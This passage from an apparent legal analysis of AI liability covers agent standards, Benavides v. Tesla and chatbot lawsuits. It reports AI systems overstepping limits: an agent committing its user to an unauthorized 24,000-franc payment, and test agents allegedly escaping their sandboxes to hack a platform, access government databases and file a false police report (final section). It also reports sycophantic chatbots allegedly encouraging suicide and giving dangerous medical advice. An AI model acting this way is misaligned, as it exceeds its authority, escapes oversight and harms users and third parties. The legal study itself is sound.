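These examples show that courts would still need ordinary negligence alongside vicarious liability. Ramakrishnan adds that using both could distort the developer's choices. For example, a developer could keep a dangerous hacking ability from criminals either by training the model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking users' identities before giving them a version that rarely refuses. The identity checks might work better. But a model that helps a criminal despite suspicious signs looks negligent, so a developer liable for its model's negligence has a reason to prefer the training.

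### Standards for agents

Choosing a comparison is even harder for software agents, because they take many steps and no two jobs are quite alike. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that does not use an error rate. The main question is where the agent departed from the task the user authorized, and the main evidence is the log of what the user and the agent did.

Yao discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had authorized the agent to arrange access but not to commit him to a large payment, and the log would show whether the agent ever asked him about it. A comparison with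 the average assistant would be much less useful here than these facts.

The standard has four parts, which Yao calls constraint verification, epistemic transparency, runtime grounding and forensic logging. Broadly, an agent should check its actions against the limits of its task, disclose how reliable its information is, confirm important steps with the user, and leave a record that investigators can follow. Yao uses the standard to define the developer's duty of care, so a developer whose agent lacked these features could be liable. If an agent strays entirely from its task, Yao compares it to an employee who goes off on a personal errand, and would also apply strict products liability.

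Developers can know requirements like these before release, which is an advantage. *Better Than Whom?*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, observes that courts judge human drivers after the fact, by reconstructing the scene and asking which risks the driver should have anticipated. Engineers, however, have to turn "reasonable" into instructions before the machine starts driving. A rule that an agent must ask before spending more than $500 is easy to program and to check in a log. Deciding how often an agent should ask is harder, because one that seeks approval for every step saves its user little work. To choose the threshold, a court or regulator would have to weigh the harm that confirmation prevents against the usefulness it takes away, much as a jury does under the risk-utility test.

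## What courts have decided about automated vehicles

Lawsuits over automated vehicles show which of these standards lawyers and judges have used. In the most important case so far, *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible under ordinary products liability law for a death involving its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. Insurance Journal calls the August 2025 verdict the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash. Fortune (2025) notes that suits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, so there are few other verdicts to compare it with.

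### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead. It is a "Level 2" system, meaning the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the car. On Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Autopilot limited the speed to 45 miles an hour. McGee pressed the accelerator to go 62, which overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on.

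According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver was on the phone with an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ends at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

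The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the fullest account of the evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later agreed that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. He knew that driving safely was his job, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car.

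McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who took Tesla to trial.

### What the jury had to decide

Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the four claims, those for negligent misrepresentation and manufacturing defect. According to the law firm WSHB, the manufacturing defect claim failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the car departed from its intended design. The ruling gives little support to the idea that a safety system departs from its intended design whenever it fails to prevent harm.

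The two remaining claims, defective design and failure to warn, were strict liability claims, so the jurors did not have to find that Tesla had been careless. Florida lets plaintiffs prove a design defect through consumer expectations, risk-utility or both, and Bloom found enough evidence for a trial under both tests. A Florida statute also requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made, which excludes some of the hindsight that *Barker* allows in California.

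The plaintiffs' main complaint was that Autopilot worked on roads it was not built for. The owner's manual said the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. The plaintiffs proposed geofencing, which uses a car's location to block a feature outside approved areas. Cadillac's Super Cruise system already had it. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

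In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac, had geofencing. That Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which Autopilot did not. Tesla also argued that restricting Autopilot to certain roads would have deprived drivers of a safety feature on all the others. Tesla's count is good evidence of industry custom but weak evidence that geofencing was infeasible, since one carmaker had already built it. It is harder to determine whether geofencing would have made Teslas safer overall, and Tesla says the plaintiffs never proved that it would.

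The second complaint concerned driver monitoring. The car sounded warnings if it did not detect hands on the wheel. A driver who ignored them received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park and then back in drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on his final drive, and was one chime away from another when he crashed. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore proposed disabling the automatic steering for a week after three strikeouts. The plaintiffs also argued for a camera that watches the driver. Tesla answered that only four models had such cameras at the time and that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. That reply is stronger against the general complaint about monitoring than against the proposed lockout, which would have required no camera because Tesla already had a record of the strikeouts.

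The third complaint was that the car did not brake. Tesla said its emergency braking was designed to brake for the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in these conditions with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not control the car. Braking for objects outside the lane would also have caused false alarms, and a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

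According to Tesla, the car's software had correctly recognized the Tahoe as a hazard outside the lane, and the engineers had decided that the car should not respond to such hazards. Carmakers must weigh missed hazards against false alarms. AI developers face a similar tradeoff when they decide how often a model should abstain, because abstaining more often prevents some wrong answers but also withholds some right ones.

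### Warnings, marketing and the driver's own fault

On the failure to warn, Tesla argued that every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she found that reasonable people could disagree about that. The name "Autopilot" suggests that the car can drive itself, and Tesla's own surveys showed that a significant number of consumers believed it could. A Tesla commercial had stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, but whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would think.

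Tesla's warnings were much more detailed than the notices on most chatbots. Tesla repeatedly warned drivers in the manual never to depend on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and used on-screen messages to tell them to keep their hands on the wheel. The two sides disputed whether McGee had read the manual. Under Florida law, an inadequate warning usually cannot have caused an injury if the user never read it, unless its inadequacy kept him from reading it. The plaintiffs argued that this exception applied because the manual was available only electronically and was hard to access. Bloom let the jury decide the claim.

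Tesla's broadest defense was that McGee alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. Bloom ruled that an injury can have several legal causes and that the plaintiffs needed only evidence that a defect was probably a substantial factor. Their experts had provided it by testifying that Autopilot made drivers complacent and that McGee would probably have paid more attention if Tesla had limited Autopilot's use. A user's carelessness therefore does not excuse the maker if the product predictably encourages it.

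### The damages

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and set compensatory damages at $129 million. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports that $59 million of this was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla owes only its 33% share of the compensatory damages, about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and are not reduced to match its share of the fault. Before the trial, Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

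The amounts do not show which design theory or test persuaded the jurors. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* takes the verdict to suggest that they agreed with the complaints about unsuitable roads and inattentive drivers. This is plausible because these were the main theories at trial.

In Florida, plaintiffs seeking punitive damages must prove more than a defect. They need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which Florida courts have compared to manslaughter. Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because jurors could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life". WSHB attributes this ruling to the combined evidence about Tesla's marketing, design choices and warnings. The plaintiffs could win compensation without proving fault, but more than 80% of the judgment is punitive and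 therefore depends on Tesla's conduct.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). In July 2026, several outside groups filed briefs supporting it. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other associations, argues that the verdict fails both design-defect tests because ordinary buyers in 2019 could not have expected features that hardly any car had, and because those features might have made the car less useful or less safe.

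The Chamber also objects in its brief that the plaintiffs called for geofencing and camera monitoring only in cars that already have Autopilot. Tesla might therefore have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance, even if driver assistance saves lives. The Chamber calls this an "innovation tax", an argument similar to Geistfeld's about the perfection tax.

This worry is justified when a system is safer than what would replace it, as in the dosing example. If liability led the developer to withdraw its system and human advisers answered all 100 million questions, injuries would rise from 20 to 50 a year, and the developer would pay for none of them. But the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to limit Autopilot, not remove it. A company that can avoid liability by adding a limit worth its cost has little reason to abandon the whole feature. The Chamber's argument is strongest against the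 braking theory, because if no car in 2019 could have stopped, Tesla had no obvious way to comply except by omitting or restricting Autopilot.

The plaintiffs had answered much of this before the trial. They said they were not demanding a perfect car, only "a far less deadly one". They argued that Tesla had led buyers to expect Autopilot to protect careless drivers, and that manufacturers must guard against carelessness they can foresee. These are good answers on misuse and monitoring. The plaintiffs also have a procedural advantage, since courts reviewing whether sufficient evidence supports a verdict view the evidence in the winner's favor. Tesla responds by requesting a new trial if any single theory put to the jury lacked support.

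The punitive damages are more open to challenge. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that promotes free enterprise, sees a tension between the plaintiffs proving their claims under a rule that requires no fault and winning damages that require extreme fault. It argues that punitive damages are unavailable when a carmaker met industry standards, worked to reduce misuse and was less to blame than someone else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the technology was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions unless they have reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree.

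Even if some punitive damages survive, the amount may be reduced. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, while Tesla argues that only its own share counts. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to an amount equal to that share.

| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
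|---|---|---|
| Three times all compensatory damages ($387 million) | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages allowed | none | $42.6 million |

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). They want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in the summer of 2026. A decision that only reduces the punitive damages would leave the jury's finding of a defect intact.

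### Cases that ended without a ruling

In 2018, Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors, claiming that one of its cars had itself driven negligently. His case came closest to testing the reasonable-machine benchmark. General Motors accepted in its reply that the car had to use reasonable care in driving, but denied liability. The two sides settled later that year, so no judge decided whether a car can be negligent, or whether its maker would have to pay if it was.

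A more serious accident involving Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, might have raised the issue again. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise settled with her, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

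This case came closer to a pure perception error than *Benavides*, because the software misjudged what had happened. But the error caused harm because the taxi was programmed to pull over after the kind of collision the software had mistakenly identified. Cruise later changed the software so that its cars would remain stopped in similar circumstances. A plaintiff could have proposed that change as a reasonable alternative design, and could also have argued, under a test like Abbott's, that a careful driver who had just hit something would have checked before moving. The case would therefore probably not have shown how courts treat an error that no reasonable precaution could prevent.

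In March 2018, Uber settled with relatives of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by its test car, within two weeks of her death. Tesla settled just before trial with the family of a driver named Huang, who had been playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier. Settlements compensate some victims sooner, but they usually keep the amount secret and never set a standard for later cases. Companies also choose which claims to settle, so the cases that reach a verdict are not a representative sample of accidents.

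### Tesla's trial wins and the newer suits

Tesla won two earlier trials in California. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, who said that Autopilot had steered her car into a curb. In October 2023 another jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The passengers claimed that the system had suddenly steered the car off a highway, but the jury found no manufacturing defect, by nine votes to three. Marquette Law School stresses that the driver had been drinking.

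The claim in that second trial was closer than anything in *Benavides* to a complaint about an unexplained machine error. The plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that the car had done something its makers never intended, while Tesla could blame the driver. In *Benavides*, the manual and the strikeout record showed what Tesla had decided to allow. The two verdicts suggest that plaintiffs do better when they can name a decision by the company and propose a different one, but two verdicts cannot establish a pattern, particularly when one case involved a driver who had been drinking and the other an innocent bystander.

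The outcome depended heavily on the victim being a bystander. Marquette Law School points out that in most states a driver who bore 67% of the fault would have recovered nothing. Most fatal Autopilot crashes, however, have killed the drivers themselves.

A driverless taxi has no driver who could take most of the blame for an accident, though other people may still share it. In 2025 a cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued the taxi company Waymo in San Francisco after a passenger opened the door of one of its driverless taxis into her path. She alleged that the taxi had stopped where it should not have, and that a system meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. The first allegation could be a dispute about a rule for where taxis may stop. The second could lead to a dispute about a residual error if the warning system works nearly all the time, which would be much harder to judge.

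Some suits concern marketing alone. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports on buyers who accuse Tesla of making false promises about self-driving. Tesla has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that there is no proof that all of them saw the disputed statement. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the plaintiffs could use Tesla's advertising without proving that McGee had seen it, because the advertising was relevant to what ordinary consumers would think.

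### Which lessons carry over to general-purpose AI

The complaint about unsuitable roads applies most directly to general-purpose AI. Suppose a developer's terms tell users not to rely on its chatbot for medicine doses, but the chatbot still answers questions about them. A patient could compare the developer to a carmaker whose manual restricts Autopilot to highways but whose car allows it on Card Sound Road. In both cases the company has identified a dangerous use and left the user to avoid it. However, preventing the dangerous use is harder for the developer. Cadillac could mark approved roads on a map, while a filter for dose questions has to interpret what people type, so it will block some harmless questions and miss some dangerous ones.

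Developers that keep records of their users' behavior may also face the argument about strikeouts. If a system has flagged the same user many times for the same dangerous behavior, a jury may ask why the developer did nothing more. The argument will be less useful to a patient who asked one question and received a wrong answer.

*Benavides* also suggests that a notice such as "The system can make mistakes" would not by itself keep a case from a jury. The plaintiffs won even though Tesla's warnings were longer, more specific and more frequent than that. But they had evidence that Tesla had encouraged people to expect more of the system than the warnings justified. A developer that has never promoted its chatbot for medical questions would be in a stronger position than one that advertises its chatbot as a health adviser.

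The division of fault could matter as much as the definition of a defect. Suppose a jury assigns 67% of the fault for a $1 million injury to a parent who ignored a notice to check the dose, and the rest to the developer. If the parent took the medicine, the developer would owe nothing in most states. If a child took it, and the state made each defendant pay only its own share, the developer would owe $330,000. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a formal method for dividing fault. The method maps how developers, users and AI systems contributed to a harm, and treats a system's safety architecture as evidence of the care taken in building it. The Miami jury divided the fault without such a method, but it had only one driver and one manufacturer to consider.

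Access to records will be at least as important in chatbot cases. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that some crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. Electrek reports that Bloom penalized the company in October 2025 for violations she considered "willful" and "deliberate". A patient would find it harder to get such help. She may have a screenshot of her conversation, but the records of what the safety filters did are usually on the developer's servers.

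Other parts of the case depend on features of cars that general-purpose AI lacks. The parties did not have to argue about whether a Model S is a product. The Society of Automotive Engineers had published guidance on what a Level 2 driver must do, and both sides could compare Tesla's choices with those made for dozens of other car models. A court judging a software agent will often have no settled division of labor between the user and the machine, and few similar systems to compare it with.

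*Benavides* is least helpful on residual errors. The plaintiffs objected to decisions that Tesla could have made differently, and they expressly denied asking for a perfect car. A patient could make the same kind of case against the dosing developer for leaving out the checking model. Once the developer has installed it, the five people still injured each year could no longer object to its absence, and they would need an argument that the *Benavides* plaintiffs did not have to make.

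## What courts have decided about chatbots and AI agents

Most of the law on chatbots so far consists of complaints, in which plaintiffs allege what they hope to prove, and a few early rulings in which judges assumed those allegations were true. The main cases rest on several legal theories.

| Legal theory | Cases | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Products liability and negligence | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
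| Products liability and negligence | *Raine v. OpenAI* and related California suits | 33 suits pending before one judge in December 2026 |
| Duty to prevent or warn of a user's crime | Florida State University shooting suit | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026 |
| Unlicensed practice of law, tortious interference, abuse of process | *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* | Filed in March 2026 |
| Unlicensed practice of medicine | Suit over the death of a woman with epilepsy | Filed in October 2026 |
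| Consumer protection | Actions by Florida, Texas and eight other states | Filed between June and October 2026 |
| Unfair competition | Suit by four advocacy groups over AI agents | Filed in November 2026 |

### The chatbot as a product in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become addicted to the app and had exchanged messages with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character moments before his death. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case before anyone presented evidence, so Judge Anne Conway took Garcia's allegations as true in her decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

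The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have ended the products liability claims if the court had agreed. Florida follows section 402A, which does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement defines products as tangible goods, but it also includes other things that are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and information as products. For example, one court rejected a products liability claim against the maker of a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab someone.

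Conway separated Garcia's complaints about what the characters wrote from her complaints about how the company had built the app. The complaints about design included the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, the characters' humanlike mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She therefore treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

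Plaintiffs can often satisfy this distinction, because a harmful output usually reaches the user when the developer has left out some safeguard. In the dosing example, a patient could say that the wrong answer reached her because there was no checking model. Once the developer has installed that model, the five patients still injured each year can complain either about the lack of a further measure, which would cost more than it saved, or about the answer itself. If courts follow Conway, a claim about the answer alone would fail because the answer is information rather than a product, and the court would not need to decide whether the error is a defect.

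Conway also let the negligence claim proceed. She found that, if Garcia's allegations were true, releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control, which is enough for a duty of care under Florida law. She allowed claims for failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, and a claim that Google had aided the company by supplying computing services tailored to its needs. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

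Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The defendants argued that the amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive that output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Speech expresses something, and she doubted that a human being makes an expressive choice when a language model strings words together.

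Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, says the court concluded that the output lacks the human intent that speech requires, a stronger claim than what Conway wrote. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that defendants in federal court usually cannot appeal such a ruling immediately. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

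The parties settled in January 2026 on confidential terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

### Product or service

*Garcia* belongs to a longer dispute about apps and online platforms. Conway's opinion discusses these earlier decisions, among others:

| Decision | Alleged cause of harm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002) | Violent ideas in a video game | Not a product |
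| *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022) | A ride-hailing app that distracted a driver, who hit the plaintiff | Product |
| *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023) | Facebook as a platform connecting its users | More like a service |
| *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023) | Particular features of social media platforms | Similar enough to tangible goods to support a products claim |
| *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024) | A dating app's lack of age detection and its display of nearby users | Product, but only in a recommendation that no judge adopted before the case ended |

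These decisions conflict less than they seem to. The California judge in *Jacobs* considered Facebook as a whole and did not decide whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. The federal judge in the social media litigation considered individual features. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), who defend companies in such cases, conclude in *USA Trends and Developments* that courts now ask whether a feature works like something products liability already covers, such as a safety mechanism, and no longer ask whether software in general is a product. They warn that even a company that eventually wins on the law may first have to disclose its design decisions and internal tests. That disclosure would help an injured patient.

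All the decisions treating software as a product come from trial-level judges, so they show a tendency more than a rule. Plaintiffs can also avoid the question of whether software is a product by suing for negligence. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that California should treat social media features as products.

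### *Raine* and the other suits against OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and became his "suicide coach".

K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) cites the case as an example of plaintiffs turning complaints about bad outputs into complaints about a system's architecture. When lawyers for other families asked to have *Raine* and seven similar suits handled together, they attributed the same alleged defects to all eight. Their filing, attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists five features that they say foster psychological dependency:

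- a persistent memory that stores intimate details
- humanlike mannerisms that suggest empathy
- a tendency to mirror and affirm the user's emotions
- prompts that keep a conversation going
- round-the-clock availability that can displace human relationships

Unlike random errors, these are features that OpenAI could change for every user, although a chatbot that forgot everything or was available only in office hours would be less useful. The families can therefore argue that OpenAI chose features that make a certain kind of conversation more likely, without having to explain why the model produced a particular sentence.

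OpenAI disputed causation in its answer, filed in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. The referrals show that a safeguard existed and operated. The family's lawyers could also cite them to argue that the system detected the danger each time and let the conversations continue, much as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* used the driver's 23 strikeouts. Nobody has tested either argument at trial.

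The parties also dispute whether developers took enough care. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design" affected users' mental health. Ramakrishnan found that developers facing such suits have generally replied that they took reasonable precautions. That defense defeats a negligence claim if the jury believes it, but it counts for less under strict products liability.

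Whether ChatGPT is a product therefore matters a great deal in California. If it is, *Barker* would require OpenAI to justify the design once the family shows that the design contributed to Adam's death. If it is a service, the family must prove that OpenAI was careless. The family would also lose its other strict liability theory, which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarizes as the claim that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. That theory has a fair chance under *Soule* because people probably share a minimum expectation that a chatbot will not help a teenager plan suicide, though they are less likely to share one about how much a chatbot should remember.

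On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases, over the Raine family's opposition, and paused them all until a single trial judge took over. By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The article still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question, and OpenAI argues that it is a service. Charbel Habib, one of the newer plaintiffs, alleges that when his 15-year-old son expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. A court could evaluate each of those missing responses as an alternative design.

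A separate case going ahead in federal court concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after conversations with ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to let OpenAI out of the case merely because a related suit was pending in state court. He did not decide who was responsible for the deaths.

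### Wrong medical and legal advice

The suits over suicide mostly concern a pattern of behavior over many conversations. A few others concern bad advice and are more like the dosing example.

In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

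Neither plaintiff has to present the advice as a rare error by a generally reliable system. The woman's parents say ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license, which suggests that it should not have produced a tapering schedule at all. If the court accepts that, it does not matter whether ChatGPT gets 99% of them right. The missing safeguard would be a refusal or a referral to a doctor, and the parties could test whether her questions would have triggered it. But to decide whether omitting it was unreasonable, a court would also have to consider the people who can't easily see a doctor and would have received a correct answer.

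*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* raises the same issue about legal advice. The fullest account is Stanford Law School's essay *Designed to Cross*, which sides with the plaintiff on most points. In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim on terms that prevented her from bringing it again. She came to feel that her lawyer had misled her and uploaded his letters to ChatGPT, whose replies supported her suspicions. She then fired him, tried to reopen the case and filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate purpose. In March 2026 the insurer, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for $10.3 million. It alleges unlicensed practice of law, tortious interference and abuse of process (misusing court procedures).

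The essay argues that the insurer should have alleged a design defect. Asking whether each answer was wrong would let plaintiffs litigate every conversation, whereas asking which controls the developer left out gives one answer for all users. Under the proposed alternative design, ChatGPT would refuse to draw legal conclusions about a particular user's situation, disclose what it does not know about the local rules, and undergo outside review before anyone used it for legal work. OpenAI had advertised that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam, and in October 2024 it changed its terms to forbid relying on ChatGPT for legal advice. The essay treats the new terms as evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk and did not change the design.

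This is a sensible way to frame the complaint, but it has two weaknesses. First, the insurer lost only money. Section 402A does not cover purely financial losses and negligence law rarely does, which helps explain why the insurer chose other theories. Second, the proposed refusal could leave people without legal help. According to the essay, Dela Torre turned to ChatGPT because it was the only legal resource she could access, and a system that refused her would also refuse people whose lawyers really had misled them.

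### Crimes by users and actions by states

Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for crimes that users committed. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 the widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

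The duty Conway recognized in *Garcia* did not depend on knowledge of a particular person. If the court in the shooting case takes the same view, it may ask whether OpenAI could foresee that some users would plan violence with ChatGPT, which is much easier to prove than knowledge of this gunman's plan. The widow would still have to show that OpenAI could control the risk and that a reasonable safeguard would probably have prevented the shooting. Florida also allows bystanders to bring strict liability claims, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted, so those claims do not require her husband to have been the user.

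A developer that has received a specific warning is in a weaker position. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. The judge issued this as an emergency order and did not find that OpenAI had done anything wrong, but it shows that a court can quickly order a narrow precaution once the company knows who the dangerous user is.

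Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that Florida was the first state to sue the company and that the penalties could run into billions of dollars. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use the complaint as a model even if Florida loses.

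Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, including that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Texas made similar allegations under its consumer protection laws the same month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

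Consumer protection law could cover errors that the other theories do not. A developer that has taken every worthwhile precaution can still mislead people about how often its system is wrong, and a state does not have to show that a defect caused any particular answer. The claim can also cover bad tax advice, for which negligence usually gives no remedy. But the developer can avoid this liability by describing its error rate accurately, without preventing any more errors. Penalties paid to a state also do not by themselves compensate the people who relied on the advice.

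### Agents that broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's technology escaped from a test and hacked another company. The breach involved neither a user nor a wrong answer. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents left their protected environments, found ways onto the open internet and hacked an online platform, and that OpenAI did not discover it until days later. The states that sued in October cite OpenAI's own admissions about the incident. Bernard and Hendrix connect the incident with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

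The plaintiffs say that developers then began investigating many more events in which models had acted without human intervention, eventually thousands. Their examples include:

- an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library
- unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database
- a false report to the Philadelphia police
- the bypassing of a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data

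They cite news reports for these incidents, but no court has made findings about them in this case, which was only weeks old in early December.

Products liability is a poor fit for the July breach because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not sold or distributed them to anyone. The hacked platform was not a customer. Negligence can cover a developer's internal use of its models, and the complaint would concern how well OpenAI isolated the test and why the company took days to notice the escape. The platform's losses could be harder to recover, since a court might treat the cost of investigating and repairing a breach as a purely financial loss.

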